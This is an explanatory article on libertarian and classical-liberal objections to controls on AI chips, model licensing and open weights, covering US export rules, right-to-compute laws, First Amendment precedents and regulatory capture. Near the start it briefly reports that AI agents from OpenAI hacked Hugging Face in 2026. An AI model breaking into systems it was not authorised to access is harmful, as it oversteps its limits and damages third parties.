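# Libertarian critiques of centralised control over AI chips and models

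## What is being controlled, and who objects

Governments and researchers have proposed, and in some cases imposed, controls on AI chips, on who may use or publish the most powerful AI models, and on how those models must behave. Libertarian and classical-liberal critics object that such controls resemble restrictions on speech, trade and association, and that they concentrate power in the state and a few large firms. Supporters answer that the most capable models may help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that a government can do little if it waits until a dangerous model is in circulation. The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked another technology firm, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bills that members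 of both American parties put forward, many of them after that incident. This account covers mostly American law because most of the dispute is taking place in the United States.

### From chips to a working model

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, far more powerful and expensive than the chip in a home computer. Developers link thousands of them in a data centre. Analysts often measure a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a supply chain in which a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the circuits. Export controls, which limit the transfer of goods or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons, apply to this supply chain,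 as would a registry of who owns which chips.

The next stage is the training run. A model begins as a network of numbers with more or less arbitrary values. The developer's software feeds it text, compares its guess about what comes next with the actual text, and shifts each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across an enormous body of material. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in operations. Afterwards the developer adjusts the model further, for instance by having people rate its answers, to teach it to refuse certain requests. A licensing rule requires a developer to get official permission before training, releasing or using a model. When the rule applies before training, a compute threshold marks which runs are large enough to need permission. Alignment requirements specify what a model must do, refuse or avoid, and they apply to the later adjustments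 and to what the finished model produces.

Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Many developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer who publishes weights loses control of them. Limits on access to hosted models therefore work as long as the host cooperates, but limits on open weights have to take effect before publication or apply to the companies that later run the copies.

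Advocates of control start with hardware because it is easier to control than data, algorithms and weights, which are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues argue that a large cluster of chips is hard to hide, that its capacity is easy to measure, and that a seller can decline to deliver it. They also warn that badly designed controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they disagree among themselves about which of the mechanisms they describe would be desirable.

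### Which controls are law

Chip export rules are the most developed of these controls. The United States already required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies with headquarters in China and certain other states wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule that extends the licences to rented computing power. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, gave the reason in its announcement: companies that could not buy the chips were able to use them remotely, through data centres in third countries. (The announcement refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

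National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another listed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this is roughly 750 H100 chips. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such a company. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need licences. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule is "interim final", a form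 that let the Commerce Department skip the usual round of public comment beforehand.

The same document rescinded an older and broader rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and controlled the export of weights for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government never enforced it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on weights was rescinded along with the rest of the rule.

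By early December, a requirement to track chips after sale was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that included Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips must install software that can report the chips' location.

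No American law requires AI developers in general to get a licence before they train or release a model. The nearest proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models, the most capable of their time, before deploying them. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article opposing the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the department could then nationalise a technology it judged too dangerous.

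Several other proposals instead let a developer release a model unless an official intervenes. They differ mainly in which official can do so.

- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN reports. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, lists its other duties, among them published risk plans, incident reports and outside review.
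- The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.
- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as one of several competing proposals. The company would itself be subject to the law it has drafted.

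Controls on access to hosted models have so far been mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government vet their most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but they may decline, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Anthropic kept one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws, and offered it to a small group of firms through Project Glasswing, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026). The exception was a Commerce Department licence order against two later Anthropic models. The order lasted from 12 to 30 June, by the company's account in The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

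Washington may tighten oversight of Chinese open-weight models while it promotes American ones. Chinese laboratories publish many of the open models that American businesses use. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, from Reuters, reports that officials have discussed making companies disclose which Chinese models they run, but have stopped short of a ban. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models has advanced in Congress.

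Rules on AI behaviour mostly cover peripheral issues. California has a statute on watermarking AI-generated content. In Congress, Hawley's GUARD Act would bar chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors and ban AI companions for minors.

| Control | Step at which it acts | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export rules | Sale of chips; renting of chips abroad | Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres | Law since 19 November 2026 |
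| Chip registration and tracking | Chips after sale | International chip registry | Proposed by researchers |
| | | Chip Security Act | Proposed; attached to the defence bill |
| | | Nvidia's tracking software for foreign customers | Voluntary company policy |
| Licensing above a compute threshold | Training run, or the finished model before release or export | Diffusion Rule's licence to export weights of closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Rescinded; never enforced |
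| | | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (review before deployment) | Proposed |
| Limits on model access | Hosted access | Licence order against two Anthropic models | Binding in June 2026; lifted |
| | | Federal vetting before release; Project Glasswing | Voluntary |
| Limits on open weights | Publication, or later use of the copies | Disclosure of Chinese models by American firms | Under discussion; no ban |
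| Alignment requirements | Adjustment after training; the model's output | California's watermarking statute | State law |
| | | GUARD Act | Proposed |

The right-hand column may soon need changing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with a Republican, and might go ahead without her co-author. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* describes proposals that go much further, including one representative's call for a pause on advanced AI development and a senator-elect's plan for a technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. President Trump can veto any of this legislation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*,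 Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, sees the prospect of a veto as an opening for a lighter law.

### The critics and their objections

Libertarians hold that individual liberty comes first in politics and that the state may use force only for narrow purposes, chiefly to protect people, their property and their contracts. Classical liberals, who belong to the older tradition of John Locke and Adam Smith, share the presumption in favour of liberty but usually leave government somewhat more to do. The distinction is loose. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he jokes that grown-up libertarians call themselves classical liberals to distinguish themselves from adolescent ones. He says more seriously that the label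 signals some thought about what the state is for, such as national defence, infrastructure and a stable setting for business.

The critics' objections come in three kinds, and it helps to keep them apart because different evidence would answer each.

One objection is that controls violate people's rights to own computers, run calculations, publish the results and trade with whom they please, and are therefore wrong even if they work perfectly. TechFreedom, a Washington think tank focused on technology law and free speech, argues largely on these grounds, and Montana has written a "right to compute" into its statutes. Reason's article objects to the GUARD Act on privacy grounds. To keep minors out, companies would have to verify every user's age, and the article quotes a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, that every conversation with a chatbot could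 then be traced to a verified identity.

Another objection is that controls work badly: they cost more than they save, miss their targets or smother useful inventions. This is an empirical claim, so a control with good enough results would refute it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, Cato's Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of regulation costly and self-defeating, but he asks for a single federal statute that overrides the states, not for no law at all. Adam Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first. He contributed to *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Reason argues similarly against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, saying that fewer people will advance the technology if the government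 may seize whatever works too well.

The remaining objection is that controls empower the wrong people. A licensing office serves whoever governs next, and the largest firms may learn to steer it against their smaller rivals, a process economists call regulatory capture. Many advocates of open-weight models argue this way, since neither a ministry nor a company can switch off a model on one's own machine. Ball fears that national-security officials will try to keep frontier AI for themselves and those they deem worthy, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". He opposes nearly all AI regulation but supports some rules against catastrophic misuse, partly because he expects the state to step in anyway and wants its role defined narrowly before it does.

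Many people reach the critics' conclusions for other reasons. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in July 2026 in urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly. Nvidia sells the chips on which such models run, and Meta has published models of its own, so commercial interest is enough to explain their position. The conservative Manhattan Institute also favours open weights, largely to compete with China. Its *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving AI laboratories relief from antitrust law if they commit to releasing open models on a schedule. It acknowledges that this is an intervention in the market, which a strict libertarian would find hard to support.

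### The constitutional terms

In American courts, the objection from rights is usually a claim under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press.

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before publication, rather than a penalty afterwards. American courts rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security. Critics compare requiring a licence to release a model with requiring a licence to print. The comparison holds only if releasing a model is a form of expression.

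The reverse case is compelled speech, in which the government orders someone to say something they do not want to say. In the classic ruling, from 1943, the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. Judges more readily accept orders to disclose plain facts about a product, such as those on a label. It is debatable whether an order about a chatbot's answers is more like the compulsory salute or the product label.

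Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law, to rules that single out speech for its content. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most rules fail.

Intermediate scrutiny is milder and applies to rules that burden expression only incidentally. In 1968 the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. It reasoned that the government had a substantial interest, unrelated to his message, in keeping the cards intact, and that the law went no further than that interest required. Governments often win under this test, so the two sides in a speech case tend to argue most over which test the judge should use.

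## The argument from rights: computing as speech, property, trade and association

The argument from rights runs in four steps.

1. People have a right to speak, to own things, to trade and to associate with one another.
2. Computing has become a means of doing each of these.
3. A control on the means burdens the right.
4. The state must therefore justify the control. The citizen does not have to justify the use.

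Hardly anyone rejects step 1. Step 2 is plainly true of computers in general, since people write, trade and organise on them. It is less obvious for a data centre full of AI chips, which the owner may use to train a chatbot or to forecast the weather. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, because a right to do something does not usually include a right to every means of doing it. For example, a radio station in the United States needs a federal licence, and the Supreme Court upheld that system in 1943 because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Critics can answer that two people running AI models do not interfere with each other in this way.

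In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault give examples of what they would count as a burden. Both work for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes emerging technologies. In one example, officials tell a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. In another, a start-up must clear a vague licensing process before releasing software, only because the software uses advanced AI. The state has identified no harmful conduct in either case. Barkley and Chinault see SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as a step in this direction. The bill would have set duties for developers above a compute threshold. They accept that its thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers, but fear that one threshold makes the next easier to pass.

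### Paper, ink and chips

The closest legal precedent for step 3, the claim that a control on the means of exercising a right burdens the right itself, is *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspaper publishers used. Minnesota introduced the tax in 1971 and in 1974 exempted the first $100,000 worth of paper and ink that each publisher used in a year. After that, only about a dozen publishers owed any tax, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune paid roughly two-thirds of the total.

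Minnesota had not censored anyone. The Court found no evidence that legislators wanted to punish the paper, but it struck down the tax even though the paper might have paid more under an ordinary sales tax. The justices objected that the tax singled out the press. Officials can threaten newspapers more easily with a special tax than with a general one, because a ruinous general tax would draw objections from every business. The justices also objected that the exemption left only a handful of large papers to pay the tax.

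Critics of AI controls compare a model's chips to a newspaper's paper and ink. They argue that a special tax on training, or a licence for it, would burden whatever people express with models, even if the rule never mentioned content. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) reports that members of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, adopted the alliance's draft bill against such taxes in July 2025. The bill would stop states from taxing AI less favourably than other things.

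Defenders of chip controls reply that a general rule on industrial hardware does not single out speakers. The 1983 opinion accepted that newspapers must pay ordinary taxes and obey antitrust law. Three years later the Court let New York close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution, because the public-health law applied to any building. An export rule based on processing performance likewise treats a company that designs drugs the same as one that sells a chatbot. Some opponents of other AI controls concede much of this. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay that attacks restrictions on software and publication, calls hardware limits by far the most feasible kind if governments are to respect individual rights. The essay also favours a simple count of operations over a licensing agency, since the same number would apply to every company.

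The bookshop ruling still gives critics an argument, because the Court said that a rule about conduct with no expressive content needs First Amendment scrutiny if it inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. It gave the paper-and-ink tax as the example. A licence for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would currently apply almost only to large general-purpose models, which produce text, images and code, and would fall on a few firms. The precedent helps critics more against such a licence than against limits on chip sales, but only if a model or its output is speech, which is disputed.

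### Membership lists and customer lists

The precedent on association also supports step 3, but there the burden came from having to disclose members' names. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general went to court to expel the NAACP, the country's leading civil-rights organisation, from the state. A judge ordered the group to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of its Alabama members. It produced most of the other records but withheld the names, and the court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the group. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so the Court reasoned that people would stay away if they expected the state to learn their names. Alabama said it wanted to know whether the NAACP was doing business in the state, but it did not need the members' names to find out.

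Some AI proposals would also create lists. One is Plan A, a proposed joint American and Chinese limit on AI development, which the blogger Scott Alexander defends in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. It would require companies that buy AI chips to register with the government, submit to inspections and ask permission before reselling them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, verify their customers' identities, much as banks do.

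The Commerce Department proposed a version of this in January 2024. According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), the proposal would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would also have required providers to collect identifying information about their customers and verify the identity of foreign ones.

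A register of chip buyers reveals much less than the NAACP membership list that Alabama demanded, because it shows who buys expensive machinery rather than what people believe. The buyers may never have met. In 1989, in a case about an age limit at dance halls, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects association for expression or intimate relationships, but that there is no general right of "social association". Organisations based and operating abroad have an even weaker claim, because the Court held in 2020 that they have no First Amendment rights. Danger can also justify disclosure. In 1928 the Court upheld a New York law that made the Ku Klux Klan file its membership list, and in the NAACP case in 1958 it distinguished that ruling by pointing to the Klan's violence.

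Critics have a better precedent from 2021, when the Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to tell the state's attorney general, in confidence, who their major donors were. The state had gathered sensitive names from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them in its investigations. The Court considered that enough to strike down the rule, without asking each charity to prove that its donors had suffered reprisals. By that reasoning, a register covering every cloud customer would be easier to challenge than one limited to very large training runs. The challenger would still have to persuade a judge that renting a server is a way of joining with others to express something.

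People who build a model together have a stronger claim. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and went on to train and publish language models. A law that forbade such a group to pool its computers or publish its work would directly restrict the group's shared purpose, just as a law that stopped a newspaper's staff from working together would restrict theirs. Few proposals would affect such a group at present. According to Alexander's essay, the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, so a threshold set near the frontier would not affect volunteers. From 2030, Plan A would ban training new open-weight models, which might affect them, depending on how its drafters defined those models.

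Critics of AI controls rarely make the argument from association, even though libertarians often defend voluntary association. Lu objects that intrusive monitoring of cloud customers may be an unreasonable search, and that an order to build decryption tools would be compelled speech. She thinks that reporting routine facts, such as how much computing power a customer used, is probably constitutional. Sponsors of a New Hampshire bill on the right to compute based it on property, expression and privacy, and left out association. Lawyers may find privacy easier to argue because they don't have to show that a company's customers form a group.

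### Property and trade

The arguments from property and trade are simpler. People may run machines they own as long as nobody else gets hurt. If two people agree on the sale of a chip, an official who forbids it overrides them both. Chinault, in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, treats computing as an extension of liberties that people already have. He argues that the state does not decide who may write, calculate or invent, so it should not limit lawful computing because of its scale or novelty. He compares AI with the printing press, the engine and electricity. These comparisons support step 2, the claim that computing is now a means of exercising older rights, and they apply to a factory's computers as much as to a publisher's.

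As claims in federal court, however, both arguments are weak. Since the late 1930s the Supreme Court has upheld ordinary economic regulation whenever legislators could have had a rational reason for it, and the challenger has to show that they could not. Foreign trade has even less protection. In 1904, in a case about imported tea, the Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, which weakens any challenge to chip export rules on this ground. Libertarians can reply that the Court was wrong and that moral rights do not depend on judges. Still, the state of the law explains why the movement wants new statutes that would give computer owners roughly the protection that federal judges now give speakers.

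### Who has to prove what

The presumption in step 4, that the state must justify its controls, has a logical argument behind it as well as a moral one. The libertarian philosopher Anthony de Jasay pointed out that proving an action harmless means ruling out an endless list of possible harms, while proving it harmful means establishing only one. Requiring citizens to prove harmlessness can therefore amount to a ban, particularly for a general-purpose tool whose future uses nobody can list. Barkley and Chinault give a similar reason for wanting the presumption written into law, saying that regulators cannot foresee the creative uses people will find for computers.

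Defenders of controls answer that societies often put the burden of proof on the maker when a mistake would be deadly. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft manufacturer must certify a new design before it carries passengers. Chinault asks that restrictions rest on "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk". His opponents say that if the harm is an engineered epidemic, waiting for it to be demonstrated would mean acting too late. Critics of controls respond that somebody can imagine a catastrophe for any powerful technology, so the same reasoning would justify controlling all of them.

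This dispute is partly about what counts as evidence, as well as who must supply it. A law could put the burden of proof on the government and let officials meet it with laboratory tests in which a model gave real help with a dangerous task. Officials could then act before anyone was harmed, without requiring anyone to prove a model harmless. Someone who agrees with the whole argument from rights could accept such a law, provided the tests were good and the restriction was no wider than the danger.

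### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana was the first state to write the argument into law. According to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), the state Senate passed the bill 50 to 0, the House passed it 61 to 38, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), any government limit on people's freedom "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

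The wording of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is almost that of strict scrutiny. If a Montana county required a permit for any home server above a certain capacity, the ordinary test for economic rules would require the owner to show that the county could have had no rational reason for it, and the county would not need any evidence. Under the Act, the county would have to show that the permit was necessary and that no milder rule would do. It would also need an interest that met the Act's definition, "of the highest order in protecting the public".

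The Act lists some interests that qualify. Officials may act against fraud, people who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres. They may also make sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk-management policy, and the Act itself requires operators of some of these systems to write one. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says that the law also requires a shutdown mechanism, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law.

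"Computational resources" covers almost any tool that helps people process, store or use information, in digital or analogue form, and read literally would include a filing cabinet. But the protection is narrower than this definition suggests. The operative sentence describes a restriction "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and a government lawyer could argue that a challenger must prove such an infringement before the burden shifts. The Act binds only state and local government, so it has no effect on federal export controls or on any federal licence for frontier models. It creates no special procedure for bringing a claim. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it, pass a law that conflicts with it, or make a particular use of computers unlawful.

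### The model bill and the other states

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* offers nearly the same text to every state, with blanks for the state's name and the relevant parts of its constitution, but leaves out Montana's separate duty on infrastructure operators. In R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, Adam Thierer, the defender of permissionless innovation, hopes that other states will take it up "to counter the fear-based narratives". He says he has advocated a right to compute in a broad sense for 34 years, though he did not help write the original bill.

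New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Some of its legislators first tried a constitutional amendment, which a later legislature could not have repealed by ordinary vote. New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025) records that a committee opposed it 17 to 0 and that the House killed it on 7 January 2026. The ordinary bill, HB 1124, did better. New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) gives its text, which follows the model closely but adds the right to privacy. In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026), ALEC's witness, told the committee that the bill would move the burden of proof from the citizen to the government, and denied that it would be a "blank check" for harmful conduct.

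The committee backed HB 1124 by 15 votes to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March. The Senate sent it to "interim study" on 14 May, according to New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. Public submissions were less favourable than the politicians. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 108, with 96 against the bill and 11 for it. The submitters were self-selected, so the count does not measure opinion in the state.

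Ohio's bill, HB 392, is still pending. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The full House had not passed it by August, and in late November the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* listed no hearing after June. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the two-year session closes at the end of December. One important difference from Montana's text is that the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* binds state agencies and local governments but expressly exempts the legislature.

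Right-to-compute bills have made less progress outside Montana. South Carolina's *Right to Compute Act* (South Carolina General Assembly, 2025) was in a House committee early in 2026, and any bill that failed to pass by the end of that session has to start again (South Carolina Association of Counties, 2026). An Idaho bill died in committee, and South Dakota's legislators were considering one, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Montana was still the only state with such a law in April 2026, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026).

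### Whom the laws protect

Gizmodo also reports the main objection to these laws, that they will mostly help large corporations by making it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. Supporters' own statements provide some evidence for this. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) notes that ALEC's model covers cloud computing and data-centre infrastructure. Hedger's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) supported the bill on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of leading internet businesses. In Ohio, Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) complained that the exception for public nuisances was too generous, warning that hostile towns could use it to raise energy rates and extract revenue from data centres after companies had built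 them.

Supporters reply that restrictions on computing hurt the weakest first. Chinault argues that a large company can pay lawyers to get it through a permit process, while a student or a start-up gives up. Barkley and Chinault add that the right covers phones, laptops and home servers as well as data centres. Montana's Act and ALEC's model bill also allow for neighbours' complaints, since both count a nuisance from a data centre as a compelling reason to act.

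Both sides have a point, but about different periods. The laws protect an individual with a laptop from restrictions that no state yet imposes, while a company that wants to build a data centre can use the protection at once, because it already has to deal with zoning boards, water rules and electricity rates. Ohio's version favours the company more. It would limit the towns and agencies with which data-centre owners most often quarrel, but leave the legislature free to license home servers, which is the case that worries Barkley and Chinault.

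## The argument from power and knowledge

Someone who thinks computing deserves no special legal protection can still oppose a licensing office for AI. The office might not know enough to judge which models are safe. Large companies might learn to influence its decisions, and politicians might use it against companies they dislike. Critics who make this argument often cite June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

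### What officials would have to know

The argument about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. When he wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), many economists believed that a planner with enough data could run an economy as well as a market does. Hayek replied that nobody could ever give the planner the data. Much of what people need to know to use resources well is local and temporary, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. The people on the spot know these things, often without being able to write them down, and the facts change before a statistician can collect them.

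Markets avoid this difficulty through prices. Hayek's example was tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else without needing to know why it has become scarce. A planner who wanted the same result would have to find out how much tin each manufacturer could spare and what could replace it.

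An office that decided in advance which AI models to allow would have a similar difficulty, because weighing a model's benefits against its dangers requires knowing what millions of people will do with it. After Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model in June, a British member of Parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). No official in Washington could have known what each of them was using it for.

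Adam Thierer makes the same point about government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in some of them. Thierer describes a market as a process of discovery, in which companies try many ideas and customers show which ones work. If the government were a part-owner, officials would have to choose the companies and technical approaches themselves. He does not oppose all rules, but he prefers taxes and regulations that apply to every industry.

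Hayek made an exception that weakens the argument when applied to AI safety. He wrote that a group of well-chosen experts may hold the best available knowledge when that knowledge is scientific, although someone still has to choose the experts. Whether a model can write working attack code is a scientific question, and a government laboratory can test it. Intelligence agencies may also know things about foreign hackers that no developer knows. Prices carry little information about harm to outsiders. A chatbot subscription does not become more expensive when another customer uses the chatbot to break into a hospital's computers. The knowledge problem is therefore a strong objection to an office that decides whether a model is good for society overall, but a weaker one to an office that tests for a few specific dangers.

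Critics often call the broader kind of office an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines can be sold in the United States. Their objection is partly about incentives. Newspapers and politicians will blame an official who approves a drug that kills people, but hardly anyone blames one who delays a good drug, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans. Other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. Defenders of the agency point to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Few American children were affected, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it in 1960 and 1961.

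A model is also harder to assess than a drug. A drug company tests a pill on patients with a particular disease and measures whether they recover, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

### Who gains from a licence

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated regulatory capture with the bans on Sunday alcohol sales in many parts of the American South. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could repeat the Baptists' reasons in public while accepting the bootleggers' support. The two groups did not need to cooperate or even speak to each other.

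In the case of AI, the Baptists are researchers and campaigners who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are large laboratories that could get a licence more easily than their rivals. The advantage comes from fixed costs. Suppose the tests, audits and lawyers needed for a licence cost $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 50 per cent.

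Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* supports this with a remark Mark Zuckerberg made in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. He said that a large company like Facebook had the resources to comply with more rules, and that a smaller one just getting started might find it harder. Reason likens recent statements from Anthropic and OpenAI to Zuckerberg's. Both companies have asked for regulation, and OpenAI said in April that the aim should not be to entrench incumbents. Reason predicts that the rules will favour companies that are already doing well, whatever the intent behind them.

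People who are not libertarians make this argument too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that open models need some guardrails. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability would keep falling until too many people could afford it for anyone to police. Their example was image recognition, where training a model to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They concluded that licensing could delay the problem by a few years at most.

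Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licensing would create its own dangers by leaving a handful of companies in charge of the best models. If thousands of applications ran on one model, a single security flaw could affect all of them. If many employers screened applicants with the same model, a person rejected by one employer could be rejected by the others too. The model's developer would also have great influence over which opinions people considered acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor called the lobbying for licences regulatory capture, and feared that licensed companies would dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

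The argument about cost does not settle whether governments should control frontier models. A few years' delay could be valuable if defenders used the time to repair vulnerable software. A government could also license only the newest and most expensive models and exempt older ones as their abilities became common.

The laboratories' proposals only partly fit the bootlegger story. As Baker Botts explains, Anthropic's policy framework would apply only to developers with very large models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would be exempt, so compliance costs would give its larger rivals no advantage over it. But a company can also capture regulation by getting a weak rule in place of a strong one. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, although the company said in June that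 states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* points out the contradiction. It also reports that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, considers the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

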